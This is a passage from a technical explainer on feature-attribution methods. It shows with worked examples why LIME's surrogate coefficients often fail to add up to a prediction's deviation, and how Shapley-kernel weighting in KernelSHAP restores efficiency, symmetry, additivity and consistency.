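| Weights | Heat | Holiday | Event | Fourth input | Sum | Intercept | Surrogate's forecast | Shortfall |
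|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 35 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 75 | 85 | 160 | 15 |
| Halved for each removed feature | 46.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 | 0 | 110 | 64.4 | 174.4 | −20 |
| Only the full set and single removals | 80 | 70 | 60 | 0 | 210 | −20 | 190 | −120 |
| Only the empty set and single additions | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 100 | 130 | 60 |
| Equal, top two features only | 35 | 25 | not kept | not kept | 60 | 92.5 | 152.5 | 30 |

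With equal weights, the surrogate predicts 160 instead of the model's 190, so the prediction gap is 30. Its intercept of 85 is 15 below the average prediction of 100, so the intercept gap is −15. The two gaps add up to the shortfall of 15.

If each removed feature halves a coalition's weight, the weighted share of coalitions that keep any given feature is two thirds. The formula from the previous section then gives heat a coefficient of $20+60\times(2/3)^2$, or 46.7. The prediction gap shrinks to 15.6, but the intercept gap widens to −35.6, so the contributions now add up to 20 more than the prediction's deviation from the average.

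If only the full set and single removals have weight, the surrogate reproduces the forecast of 190 exactly, but its contributions total 210, the furthest from 90. Removing any one feature from the actual day lowers the forecast steeply. The linear surrogate extends those drops at the same rate and predicts −20 for an ordinary day, for which the model forecasts 100. If only the empty set and single additions have weight, the intercept is exactly right, but the surrogate leaves out the joint effect of 60 and its contributions total 30. Covert and colleagues prove that these two weightings always yield the one-at-a-time effects, which is why the totals match those found earlier by switching the features off or on individually.

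Choosing the surrogate with the best fit score does not solve the problem. In the earlier table of kernel widths, the best-fitting surrogate's coefficients total 169.5, while those at the default width total 85.5, only 4.5 short of 90. That shortfall is small because two large gaps, about 25 and −20.5, nearly cancel. At a width of about 1.27 they cancel completely, and the coefficients are 40, 30 and 20, exactly the Shapley values, but the surrogate still predicts only 167 for the day. Passing the test is therefore not evidence that the surrogate is accurate.

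A surrogate can also have a good fit score despite a large prediction gap, because the score averages over a whole neighbourhood. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (Burger, 2026) trained a neural network on synthetic data with two features and fitted logistic surrogates around 50 points on its decision boundary. The mean squared difference between surrogate and network was 0.1094 close to those points and 0.0536 over the full neighbourhoods, which correspond to typical errors in probability of about 33 and 23 percentage points. LIME's errors may be smaller, since Burger's surrogates gave no extra weight to nearby copies and the points lay where a classifier's output tends to change fastest.

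*Regional Explanations* (2026) shows how common the sign changes described earlier can be. In its LIME explanations of a random forest trained on German credit data, slightly changing the kernel width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients. When contributions depend this much on a setting, we cannot rely on their total to be stable.

### Equal weights and the Banzhaf value

The coefficients in the first row of the table are the Banzhaf values, as they are with a very wide kernel. Heat's coefficient is the average forecast over the eight coalitions with heat minus the average over the eight without it. Each coalition without heat can be paired with the one that adds only heat, so this difference is the average of eight marginal contributions. Two of them are 80 and six are 20, so the average is 35. Covert and colleagues give a general proof and also derive the intercept, which is the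 average output over all coalitions minus half the sum of the coefficients. Here the intercept is 122.5 − 37.5 = 85.

How much of a joint effect the coefficients include depends on how many features produce it. Suppose that a kernel treats the features independently, as in the first two rows, and let $q$ again be the weighted share of coalitions that keep a given feature. If $k$ features produce a joint effect $c$, each one's coefficient includes $c\,q^{k-1}$ of it, because the other $k-1$ must be present too. Together they receive

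$$k\,q^{k-1}\,c,$$

when a division of the deviation should give them $c$. With equal weights, $q$ is one half. The coefficients then include all of a two-feature effect, three quarters of a three-feature effect and half of a four-feature effect. In the forecast, 45 of the joint 60 is included, which with the separate 20 and 10 makes 75.

LIME with equal weights therefore passes the test for any model whose joint effects involve at most two features, as long as its copies represent absent features the same way the value function does. A narrower kernel raises $q$, so the contributions from each two-feature effect add up to more than the effect itself. The correct value of $q$ is about 0.58 for three-feature effects and about 0.63 for four-feature effects, so no single kernel width is right for a model that combines effects involving different numbers of features.

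The Banzhaf value has an advantage over the Shapley value that game theorists call *2-efficiency*. If two features merge into one, the merged feature's value is the sum of the two original values. Heat and holiday have Banzhaf values of 35 and 25, and a merged "hot holiday" feature has a Banzhaf value of 60. Its Shapley value is also 60, but the separate Shapley values, 40 and 30, add up to 70. The merger also raises the event's Banzhaf value from 15 to 30. Covert and colleagues say that the choice between efficiency and 2-efficiency may depend on the use. An analyst who is unsure whether to treat two columns as one feature might prefer Banzhaf values, but they do not divide the deviation among the features.

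### What would guarantee the total

According to Covert and colleagues, a weighted surrogate is guaranteed to satisfy efficiency for every model only if the empty and full coalitions both have infinite weight. Finite weights can still produce the right total for a particular model, as happened when the gaps cancelled.

Least squares accepts an error at one coalition if that reduces the weighted errors elsewhere. Suppose the empty and full coalitions have weight $W$ and the other fourteen have weight 1. Solving the regression for the demand forecast gives a shortfall of

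$$\frac{30}{1+W}.$$

With equal weights, $W=1$ and the shortfall is 15. Raising $W$ to 9 reduces the shortfall to 3, and raising it to 99 reduces it to 0.3. The shortfall approaches zero as $W$ grows but remains positive for any finite $W$.

The Shapley kernel gives infinite weight to the samples with no features present and with all features present. This forces the regression's intercept to equal the model's output with no features present, and its coefficients to sum to the output with all features present minus that intercept. If the output with no features present is the average prediction, the coefficients therefore sum exactly to the prediction's deviation from the average. LIME's kernel instead gives its lowest weight to a copy that keeps none of the case's feature values.

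More copies would not help. *GRALIS* (2026) separates numerical error from structural error, which remains however much computation goes into the estimate. It draws this distinction for its own attribution method, which can also use LIME's locality kernel. The measured gap between the contributions' sum and the prediction's deviation from the average was about 0.40, with a spread of 0.18. Because that figure comes from a different method, it does not estimate LIME's typical shortfall.

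The two constraints fix the sum of the contributions but not how it is divided among the features. If the other coalitions keep equal weights, the contributions in the example approach 38.75 for heat, 28.75 for the holiday, 18.75 for the event and 3.75 for the fourth input. These sum to 90, but the fourth input receives a share even though it never affects the forecast. Shapley values also require particular weights for the coalitions in between, which a later section derives. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choices of kernel, loss and penalty as heuristic, and show that these choices do not generally recover the Shapley values.

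### When LIME passes anyway

Without the joint effect, the forecast would be $100+20h+10d$, and the surrogate could reproduce the forecasts for all sixteen coalitions exactly. Least squares would then give that fit under any weights that determine the coefficients. Both gaps would be zero, the coefficients would be 20, 10, 0 and 0, and their sum of 30 would equal the deviation.

This result holds only without a penalty. If each coalition appears once in the data and the penalty $\lambda$ is 1, every coefficient shrinks by a fifth, and the total falls from 30 to 24. With LIME's usual 5,000 copies, a penalty of 1 is negligible, but in an experiment by Garreau and von Luxburg a penalty of 1,000 visibly pulled the coefficients towards zero.

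For the contributions to add up, the surrogate must also keep every feature that affects the output. If LIME keeps only heat, the total is 20. Shortening a list of Shapley values is less of a problem because the chart can combine the remaining features into one bar without changing the total. With LIME, the omitted features may never have been in the fitted model.

Finally, the sum must be checked using the same definition of an absent feature that LIME uses. So far the definitions have matched, because when LIME changes one of this day's yes-or-no inputs, the input takes the value it would have on an ordinary day, just as in the value function. For other cases and other baselines, the two definitions differ.

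### Absent means different in tabular LIME

To remove a feature, tabular LIME gives it a value (or, for continuous features, a bin) different from the case's own. Covert and colleagues argue that this does not fully remove the feature, because the replacement still depends on the original value. This affects the explanation for an ordinary day, whose forecast of 100 equals the average, so there is no deviation to divide. A copy that differs from this day in every input is a hot holiday with an event, for which the model forecasts 190. With equal weights, LIME assigns −35 to the cool weather, −25 to the absence of a holiday and −15 to the absence of an event, a total of −75 even though the deviation is zero.

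The result also depends on the baseline. If all sixteen combinations of inputs are equally common in the training data, the average forecast is 122.5, not 100, and the deviation for the hot holiday with an event is 67.5. LIME's equal-weight coefficients still total 75, which is now 7.5 too much instead of 15 too little. Anyone who reports the result therefore has to say which baseline they used.

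For continuous features, the default binning keeps LIME's contributions from adding up even when the model is linear. The earlier example had a feature spread evenly from −10 to 10, with a weight of 2 and a value of 1. If that is the model's only feature, the prediction is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the deviation is 2. LIME's coefficient is 6.7, so the shortfall is −4.7. The prediction gap accounts for −3 of this, because the surrogate predicts 5 for every case in the bin from 0 to 5. The intercept gap accounts for the other −1.7, because the surrogate's intercept is about −1.7, the model's average output in the other three bins.

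The intercept gap arises because LIME compares the case's bin with the other bins instead of with the average over all bins. Garreau and von Luxburg's formulas imply that, for a model without joint effects, each coefficient is $p/(p-1)$ times the difference between the feature's average effect in the case's bin and its average effect over all $p$ bins. With the default four bins, this factor is 4/3, so each contribution is a third larger than the difference itself, whatever the kernel width.

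The prediction gap arises because cases in the same bins share one surrogate, but the model's output usually varies within those bins. Garreau and von Luxburg therefore conclude that LIME does not satisfy local accuracy. In the example, the coefficient equals the deviation only when the feature's value is 3.33. It is too large for smaller values and too small for larger ones.

More bins reduce both errors. With ten bins, the factor falls to 10/9, and the coefficient for a value of 1 is 2.2, close to the correct 2. Garreau and von Luxburg also suggest switching binning off if the exact value matters. For a linear model with continuous features, each slope times the feature's standardised value is then that feature's Shapley value. These products, unlike the slopes alone, pass the test if the penalty is negligible.

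Text and image LIME use a different reference point, the model's output when everything is removed, leaving an empty document or a fully covered picture. Even for a model without joint effects, the contributions add up to the prediction minus this output, which may be far from the average prediction over real documents or pictures.

### A comparison on census data

If contributions must sum to the deviation, any change in the deviation must change their sum by the same amount. Suppose the engineers raise the forecast for a hot holiday with an event by 12 units and leave the forecasts for all other days unchanged. The Shapley values of heat, holiday and event each rise by 4, for a total of 12. LIME's equal-weight coefficients each rise by 3, for a total of 9. If holidays and events each occur on one training day in ten, the total rises by less than 2 under the default kernel, because few copies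 combine all three conditions. The rest of the change goes into the prediction gap and the intercept.

Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, examined how the two methods respond to a change of this general kind. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees once on UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel then replaced each person's age with the midpoint of a range before passing it to the model. The six versions used three, five or ten ranges, which either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people. Patel explained the same 120 test cases with the original ages and in every version, repeating each explanation with different random seeds.

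Patel computed Shapley values with KernelSHAP, which uses a regression like LIME's but with the weights and constraints that produce them. In all 3,240 explanations, the contributions summed to the deviation to within $2.2\times10^{-16}$, the limit of ordinary computer arithmetic. As Patel points out, KernelSHAP is constructed to guarantee this match. It estimated the values from 1,500 sampled coalitions, and the individual contributions changed between runs, so they can be wrong even when their sum is exact.

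Patel did not calculate a corresponding shortfall for LIME, but measured the surrogate's fit. With the original ages, the median $R^2$ was 0.545, and about a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. The median stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 when the ages changed, and rose to about 0.62 with LIME's own binning switched on. As the forecast example showed, a better fit does not necessarily mean that the contributions add up more closely to the prediction's deviation from the average.

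The more informative result is the correlation, across the cases in each version, between the size of the change in age's attribution and the size of the change in the predicted probability. For KernelSHAP, Patel found correlations from 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, they ranged from −0.16 to 0.24, which Patel summarises as about 0.10. Even KernelSHAP would not be expected to reach a correlation of 1, because efficiency applies to the total of the attributions and not to age's alone, and changing the ages also altered the background data and therefore the baseline.

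Patel offers three explanations for the difference and says that the experiment cannot separate them.

- Shapley values have to account for a change in the deviation, whereas LIME's intercept can absorb a change in the level of the output.
- The two methods were not explaining quite the same thing. For KernelSHAP, grouping the ages is equivalent to explaining the original model with grouped ages in both the case and the background data. LIME still fits a straight line to the ungrouped ages, which tends to smooth out the steps that grouping creates.
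- LIME's random variation may hide a real response. The predictions themselves moved little, with a median change of at most about half a percentage point in any version.

The run-to-run noise makes the third explanation plausible. When only the random seed changed, age's attribution moved by a median of 0.0003 for KernelSHAP and 0.0022 for LIME. These figures are in different units, because KernelSHAP's values are probabilities and LIME's coefficients, with binning off, are slopes. After Patel converted each to a share of the explanation's total absolute attribution, LIME was still about five times noisier. LIME's response to the grouped ages exceeded its noise in only two of the six versions, while KernelSHAP's exceeded its noise in all six, by factors of 2.4 to 59.

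Patel acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with noise. Explanations before and after the change used the same random draws, but the noise measurement compared different draws, so a response smaller than the noise could still be real. KernelSHAP also had more resources than LIME. It averaged each of its 1,500 coalitions over 40 background cases, while LIME used 5,000 copies in total.

Changing the ages made little difference to which features ranked as most important. The median rank correlation between the old and new orderings was at least 0.979 for both methods, and in the median case the top three features were the same. The differences were in the magnitudes, which determine how the deviation is divided. Patel studied one data set, one altered feature and one type of model, and warns against applying the numerical results to others.

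## Testing the other fairness properties

Contributions can add up to the correct total and still be unfair. In the earlier example, the fourth input received 3.75 of the 90 units even though the model did not use it. Symmetry, the null-feature property, additivity and consistency therefore need separate tests.

These tests are easy to run because LIME accepts any function in place of a model. A tester can write a small function whose fair division is obvious and explain it with the same training data, case and settings as the real model. If LIME fails on the small function, those settings do not guarantee the property. A pass is weaker evidence because the real model may contain joint effects that the small function lacks.

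Most of the conditions for passing come from an appendix where Covert and colleagues treat LIME as a weighted regression over all coalitions. In practice, LIME draws its copies at random, so a coalition's effective weight is its kernel weight times how often the sampling produces it. Some of the failures below come from the sampling, not the kernel.

### Symmetry

We can test symmetry by choosing two features and using LIME to explain a function that returns 60 when both have the same values as in the case being explained, and 0 otherwise. The two features affect the function's output in the same way, so their coefficients should be equal apart from sampling noise.

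Covert and colleagues show that a surrogate gives interchangeable features equal coefficients if the kernel depends only on how many features are present and the penalty ignores the order of the features. Swapping the coefficients of two interchangeable features in the best-fitting surrogate changes neither the error nor the penalty, so the swapped surrogate fits equally well. But the regression has only one best solution, so the two coefficients must already have been equal.

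This argument fails when the two features keep their values at different rates. Suppose the first feature keeps its value in a quarter of the copies and the second in half of them, independently of each other. With equal kernel weights, each feature's coefficient is 60 times the share of copies that keep the other feature, so the first gets 30 and the second gets 15. Both Shapley values are 30 if absent features take their values from a single reference case that differs from this one in both features.

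Default settings can produce these frequencies. With four bins, a continuous feature stays in its bin in about a quarter of the copies, while a yes-or-no feature split evenly in the training data keeps its value in half of them. The default kernel doesn't correct the imbalance, and with two features it changes the coefficients to 36.6 and 20.5.

In general, when LIME varies the features independently, the feature whose value is rarer gets a larger share of a joint effect. The demand forecast with rare holidays and events already had this problem. All three conditions were equally necessary for the joint effect of 60, but it added about 4.1 to the coefficients of the holiday and the event and only 0.9 to heat's, because half of the training days were hot.

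Unequal numbers do not always violate symmetry, however. If absent features take their values from background data with the same frequencies, the Shapley values in the two-feature example are 33.75 and 18.75. The features are no longer interchangeable, because one is more likely than the other to match the case by chance when absent. A tester therefore has to define absence before calling a division asymmetric.

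The image version of LIME keeps each patch with probability one half, and its kernel depends only on the number of covered patches (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021). *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* tests it on handwritten digits with a function that returns 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is bright and 0 otherwise. When the shape was spread over $p$ patches, each of them received about $1/2^{p-1}$, even if it contained very little of the shape. Symmetry requires these values to be equal, since covering any one of the patches stops the detection.

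Shortening the explanation can also break symmetry. If three features produce a joint effect of 60 and LIME keeps only two of them, the third gets no coefficient. Which feature is left out depends on sampling noise.

### The null-feature property

This test adds a column to the data and wraps the model in a function that discards the column before calling the model. The added column's coefficient should be zero apart from noise. Retraining the model with a column of random numbers would be a different test, because the model might learn to use them. The kernel width should stay fixed, since the default width grows with the number of columns. Repeating the test with different random seeds shows how far a coefficient can be from zero by chance, which helps in judging the small coefficients of real features.

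A surrogate passes the test for unused features if its weighted samples vary each feature independently. The samples that keep the unused feature then have the same mix of other feature values as the samples that change it, so the two groups have the same average output and the feature's coefficient is zero.

Default tabular LIME meets this condition. It draws each feature separately, and its kernel multiplies a copy's weight by the same factor for every changed feature, so the features remain independent after weighting. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients of unused features converge to zero for any bounded model. They also ran LIME on a wine-quality model that did not use the last six features, and the coefficients of those features scattered around zero.

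Independence is sufficient for the property but not necessary. Covert and colleagues note that the property holds for equal weights and also for the Shapley kernel, whose weights do not make the features independent. It does not hold for every choice of weights.

Suppose a model has three features, of which the first two add 60 only when both are present and the third does nothing. To save computation, an analyst runs the model on just five coalitions: the empty set, each feature alone, and all three together. Least squares with equal weights gives

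$$g(z)=-15+22.5\,z_1+22.5\,z_2+22.5\,z_3.$$

The unused third feature gets the same coefficient as each of the other two. Each feature appears once alone, with an output of 0, and once in the full set, with an output of 60, so the three are indistinguishable in these samples. Adding the three pairs corrects this, and the coefficients become 30, 30 and 0.

A more realistic failure would arise if a LIME-style tool used real past days as its samples. Suppose the city closes a street on every event day and on no other day, and the demand model receives this information but does not use it. The event and closure columns are then identical. If heat, holidays and events otherwise vary independently, each occurring on half of the days, the event's coefficient with equal weights is 15. A slight ridge penalty would split it equally between the event and the closure, 7.5 each. Tabular LIME avoids this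 by breaking up such correlations, but it then runs the model on days that could not occur.

Image LIME passes only approximately, because its kernel does not multiply a sample's weight by the same factor for each covered patch. Garreau and Mardaoui show that irrelevant patches get exactly zero if the shape the model detects lies within one patch, and approximately zero if it spans several and the kernel is wide. The error can also be small at the default width. In a picture of three patches where two together add 60 to the prediction, the irrelevant third patch gets about 0.5 and the other two get about 46 each.

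### Additivity

To test additivity, one explains two functions and their sum using the same copies, which usually means resetting the random seed before each run. Each feature's coefficient for the sum should equal the total of its coefficients for the two functions. A quicker version is to double the model's outputs and check that every coefficient doubles.

Without feature selection, LIME's intercept and coefficients are

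$$\hat\beta=(Z^\top W Z+\lambda D)^{-1}Z^\top W y.$$

The matrix $Z$ records which features each copy keeps, with a column of ones for the intercept. $W$ holds the weights, $D$ marks the coefficients to which the penalty $\lambda$ applies, and $y$ holds the model's outputs. Everything in front of $y$ depends on the copies and settings but not on the model, so adding two models' outputs also adds their coefficients.

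Covert and colleagues state the property for regression without a penalty, but the formula shows that it also holds with a fixed ridge penalty. Garreau and von Luxburg derive the same result for tabular LIME and confirm it on two kernel functions and their sum. Mardaoui and Garreau find it for text, and Garreau and Mardaoui find it for images.

Additivity also limits how much a small change in the model can alter the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove a bound on the distance between two models' coefficient vectors. For ten features with the default bins and width, the bound is about 14 times the largest difference between the models' outputs. If their predicted probabilities never differ by more than 0.001, their coefficient vectors are at most about 0.014 apart. The bound applies to the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows, so it doesn't cover sampling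 noise.

The lasso breaks additivity. The demand forecast can be split into two models, one with heat's separate 20 units and the other with the holiday's 10 and the joint 60. With equal weights and no penalty, heat's coefficients in the two models are 20 and 15, which add up to its coefficient of 35 in the whole model. A lasso penalty that pulls every coefficient 10 units towards zero reduces these to 10 and 5, which add up to 15, but heat's coefficient in the whole model is 25. The doubling test also fails, because doubling the forecast raises heat's coefficient from 25 to 60 instead of 50.

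Choosing features by looking at the outputs can also break additivity. If LIME keeps only the most important feature and uses no lasso, its explanation of the whole forecast is 35 for heat, but its explanations of the two parts are 20 for heat and 25 for the holiday. Any other setting that the software tunes separately for each model, such as a kernel width found by search, can have the same effect.

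A tester also has to add the models' outputs on the scale that LIME explains. Boosted-tree classifiers usually add the trees' outputs as log-odds and then convert the sum to a probability. So explanations of the individual trees do not add up to an explanation of that probability, whether they come from LIME or Shapley values.

### Consistency

What Lundberg and Lee call *consistency* is Young's strong monotonicity, applied to two models: a feature's contribution must not fall if none of its marginal contributions does. With $v$ for the old model and $v'$ for the new one, if

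$$v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S)\ \ge\ v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$$

for every coalition $S$ without feature $i$, then $\phi_i(v')\ge\phi_i(v)$.

The test is to explain the model before and after a change of this kind. Suppose the engineers raise the holiday's separate effect in the demand forecast from 10 to 30. Heat's marginal contributions do not change, so its contribution should not change either, and the holiday's should not fall. With equal weights and all features kept, heat's coefficient stays at 35 and the holiday's rises from 25 to 45. If LIME keeps only one feature, it reports 35 for heat before the change and 45 for the holiday afterwards, so heat disappears from the explanation although its effect in the model is the same.

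Apart from sampling noise, default tabular LIME is consistent as long as it keeps all the features and the test uses LIME's own way of removing them. Because LIME varies the features independently, each coefficient is a weighted average of the feature's marginal contributions, with nonnegative weights. The coefficient therefore cannot fall if some of those contributions rise and none fall.

The five-coalition surrogate is not consistent. The third feature never changes the model's output, and it would not change the output of a model that always returns 0. Consistency therefore requires the feature's contribution to be equal in both models, but the surrogate gives it 22.5 in the first and 0 in the second.

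Covert and colleagues say that weighted regressions have a property called marginalism, which sounds similar but is much easier to satisfy. It applies only when the marginal contributions of *all* features are the same in both models, so the models differ only by a constant. For example, adding 50 units to every forecast changes the intercept but not the coefficients.

### What the uniqueness theorem proves

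The best-known argument that LIME divides credit wrongly is a theorem by Lundberg and Lee. It covers every explanation that consists of a constant plus one number for each feature present, which includes LIME's. According to the theorem, only Shapley values satisfy local accuracy, consistency and *missingness*, which requires features absent from the case to get zero. LIME treats every feature of the case as present, so it satisfies missingness automatically. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any method in this class whose numbers are not Shapley values violates local accuracy, consistency or both.

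The theorem is false as stated. It rests on Young's result, which also requires symmetry, and Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out because they believed that consistency implies it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a rule that removes the features in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in the output. Suppose two features add 1 each when alone and 3 together. Removing the first lowers the output from 3 to 1, and removing the second lowers it from 1 to 0, so they get 2 and 1 even though they are interchangeable. The credits still sum to 3. The rule is also consistent, because each feature's credit is one of its marginal contributions and cannot fall if none of those contributions falls.

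Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that also requires symmetry among the features that are present. A method that does not give Shapley values must therefore violate efficiency, consistency or symmetry. The thesis also shows that the formula printed in the original theorem has the wrong weights, since its contributions in one example total 1 instead of 2. The survey by Sarpong and Commey still states the theorem without the symmetry condition.

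The correction does not help LIME, which fails efficiency in any case. But the theorem concerns how a method behaves across all models, so it cannot show that the numbers for one prediction are wrong. For example, at a kernel width of about 1.27, LIME's coefficients for the demand forecast were exactly the Shapley values. The theorem also doesn't give the size of an error, which the shortfall measures directly. And consistency compares two models, so a single explanation can't be inconsistent.

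To test whether the difference matters to people, Lundberg and Lee described a sickness score that is 5 with fever or cough alone, 2 with both and 0 with neither, and asked 30 people to divide the score of 2 between the symptoms. The most common answer was much closer to the Shapley values than to LIME's coefficients. The Shapley values are 1 each, because a symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second. With the default tabular width, and each symptom kept in half of the copies, LIME's coefficients would be about 0.13 each. However, Shapley values are designed for dividing a total, so the study doesn't show which method better describes how the model behaves near the case.

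In the table, "default LIME" means the tabular version with its standard sampling, kernel and ridge penalty. The entries for consistency and the null-feature property use LIME's own definition of an absent feature, and those for symmetry assume a value function under which the features are interchangeable.

| Property | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Default LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | yes | no | no |
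| Symmetry | yes | yes | only if the sampling keeps the features equally often and LIME drops neither |
| Null feature | yes | yes | yes, apart from sampling noise |
| Additivity | yes | yes | yes, with the same copies and no feature selection |
| Consistency | yes | yes | yes, apart from sampling noise, if LIME keeps all features |

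## Making a surrogate's contributions add up

With equal weights, LIME gives the demand forecast's features 35, 25, 15 and 0, which leaves 15 of the 90 units unassigned. An analyst can make the contributions sum to 90 by scaling them up, by constraining the regression to reach that total, or by adding that constraint and also changing how the regression weights coalitions.

| Repair | Heat | Holiday | Event | Fourth input | Total | Properties it lacks |
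|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LIME, equal weights) | 35 | 25 | 15 | 0 | 75 | efficiency |
| Scale in proportion | 42 | 30 | 18 | 0 | 90 | additivity, consistency |
| Force the total, equal weights | 38.75 | 28.75 | 18.75 | 3.75 | 90 | null feature, consistency |
| Force the total, Shapley weights | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 90 | none |

### Scaling the coefficients

The easiest repair is to multiply every coefficient by 90/75, or 1.2. This keeps zero coefficients at zero and equal coefficients equal, and it requires no extra information except the average prediction.

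Rescaling breaks additivity because the factor depends on the model. Suppose the forecast is again the sum of two models, one with heat's separate 20 units and the other with the holiday's 10 and the joint 60. In the first model, LIME gives heat the full 20, so the factor is 1. In the second, its coefficients are 15 for heat, 25 for the holiday and 15 for the event. They total 55 against a deviation of 70, so the factor is about 1.27. Adding the two models' rescaled results gives heat 39.1, the holiday 31.8 and the event 19.1, but rescaling the coefficients for the whole forecast gives 42, 30 and 18.

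Consistency fails for the same reason. If the engineers raise the holiday's separate effect from 10 to 30, heat's rescaled contribution drops from 42 to 40.5, although heat's effect in the model hasn't changed.

These errors are small, but scaling can produce large ones when positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel. Suppose the combination of heat, holiday and event *cuts* demand by 39 units. LIME's coefficients are then 10.25, 0.25 and −9.75, which total 0.75, while the deviation is −9. The scaling factor is therefore −12, and heat's contribution becomes −123. If the combination cuts demand by 41 units instead, the total is −0.75, the deviation is −11, and heat's contribution becomes +143. Heat's Shapley value only falls from 7 to 6.3. With a cut of exactly 40, the coefficients total zero, so no factor can make them add up to the deviation.

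### Forcing the total

The analyst can also constrain the regression so that its coefficients sum to 90, rather than correcting them afterwards. If all coalitions have equal weight, the constraint raises each of the four coefficients by 3.75, an equal share of the missing 15 units, including the coefficient of the input that the model does not use.

The division now depends on how many ignored inputs the data contain. With ten instead of one, each of the thirteen inputs gains about 1.15, and the ignored ones together receive 11.5 of the 90 units. If there are no ignored inputs, heat, holiday and event gain 5 each, and the result is 40, 30 and 20, exactly the Shapley values. Forcing contributions to add up to the total under equal weights always gives the Shapley values when there are three features or fewer, but the results can differ when there are four or more.

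Requiring the contributions to sum to the deviation at least preserves additivity. *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016) shows that a least-squares fit stays linear in the value function as long as its constraints are also linear in it, which this requirement is.

Game theorists studied such fits long before explainable AI. *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998) examines all the divisions that come from a regression with a required total and weights that depend only on a coalition's size. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2025) restates the definition in terms of each coalition's *excess*, which is its output minus the sum of its members' contributions. A least-square value is the division that makes the excesses vary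 as little as possible, given the weights and the required total.

Every member of this family is efficient, symmetric and additive. Each also gives the correct division for a model without joint effects, and raising the output of a single coalition never lowers its members' contributions. But nearly every choice of weights gives a different division, so these properties don't determine how to share the 90 units. By the uniqueness theorem, only the Shapley value also gives zero to every feature the model ignores. The next step is to find the weights that produce it.

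### The Shapley kernel

The weights are

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)},$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $|S|$ is the number in the coalition, and $\binom{n}{|S|}$ is the number of coalitions of that size. For four features, this gives 1/4 to each single feature, 1/8 to each pair and 1/4 to each set of three.

Charnes, Golany, Keane and Rousseau showed in 1988 that a regression with such weights returns the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee brought the result to machine learning, finding that LIME's regression also returns them if it uses this kernel, squared error and no penalty. An early version of their paper proved this for up to ten features and checked larger cases numerically. Musco and Witter (2024) prove it for any number of features in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*.

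The formula divides by zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite. This forces the regression to match both outputs exactly, because any error there would outweigh all the others. A computer can't use infinite weights, so the analyst instead fixes the intercept at the output with no features present, here 100, and replaces the last coefficient with 90 minus the sum of the others. Least squares then finds the remaining coefficients.

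Both conditions are necessary. With the same weights on the other fourteen coalitions, the contributions total about 44 without the condition for the full coalition and about 127 without the one for the empty coalition.

The regression itself is short enough to do by hand. Multiply each coalition's output, measured from 100, by its weight, and add up these products over all the coalitions that contain a given feature. Call the result the feature's score $b_i$. The full coalition isn't included, since the constraint already takes care of it. Musco and Witter's algebra reduces the solution to

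$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\frac{n}{n-1}\,(b_i-\bar b),$$

where $\bar b$ is the average score. Everyone starts with an equal share, 22.5 in this case, and gains or loses according to how far their score is from the average.

| Feature | From single features | From pairs | From sets of three | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 5 | 8.75 | 35 | 48.75 | 40 |
| Holiday | 2.5 | 6.25 | 32.5 | 41.25 | 30 |
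| Event | 0 | 3.75 | 30 | 33.75 | 20 |
| Fourth input | 0 | 3.75 | 15 | 18.75 | 0 |

The average score is 35.625. Heat's score is 13.125 above average, and adding 4/3 of that difference, 17.5, to the equal share of 22.5 gives a contribution of 40. The fourth input has a nonzero score because it belongs to coalitions whose other members raise the forecast. Its score is 16.875 below average, and subtracting 4/3 of that difference, 22.5, from the equal share gives a contribution of zero.

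It is easier to see why these weights are used if the regression includes coalitions of only one size at a time, with the total still forced to 90.

| Coalitions used | Heat | Holiday | Event | Fourth input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Pairs | 35 | 25 | 15 | 15 |
| Sets of three | 50 | 40 | 30 | −30 |
| **Average** | **40** | **30** | **20** | **0** |

None of the three divisions gives the fourth input zero, but their plain average does. Funaki and colleagues credit Dragan (1992) with showing that, in general, the Shapley value is the average of $n-1$ divisions, one for each size from 1 to $n-1$.

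Weighting all coalitions equally gives some coalition sizes more influence than others. Once the total is fixed, the regression only determines the differences between features' contributions, and only coalitions that contain exactly one of two features help to determine the difference between them. With four features, these coalitions are two single features, four pairs and two sets of three. The pairs therefore count double, and the fourth feature gets (15 + 2 × 15 − 30)/4, or 3.75. The Shapley kernel corrects for this by halving the weight of each pair. The imbalance grows quickly with the number of features, and with ten features, equal weights give coalitions of five 70 times as much influence as single features.

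### Estimating from a sample of coalitions

The regression gives exact Shapley values only if it includes all $2^n$ coalitions, so it doesn't avoid the heavy computation of the original formula. KernelSHAP, Lundberg and Lee's practical version, therefore samples coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, runs the model on them, and fits the constrained regression to the results.

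The contributions still sum exactly to the deviation, because the constraint that enforces this total needs only the empty and full coalitions. But the individual contributions can be far off. Suppose the sample for the demand forecast contains only three coalitions: heat alone, the holiday alone and the event alone. The regression fits all three perfectly with contributions of 20, 10 and 0. The constraint then assigns the remaining 60 units, the largest contribution, to the fourth input, which the model ignores.

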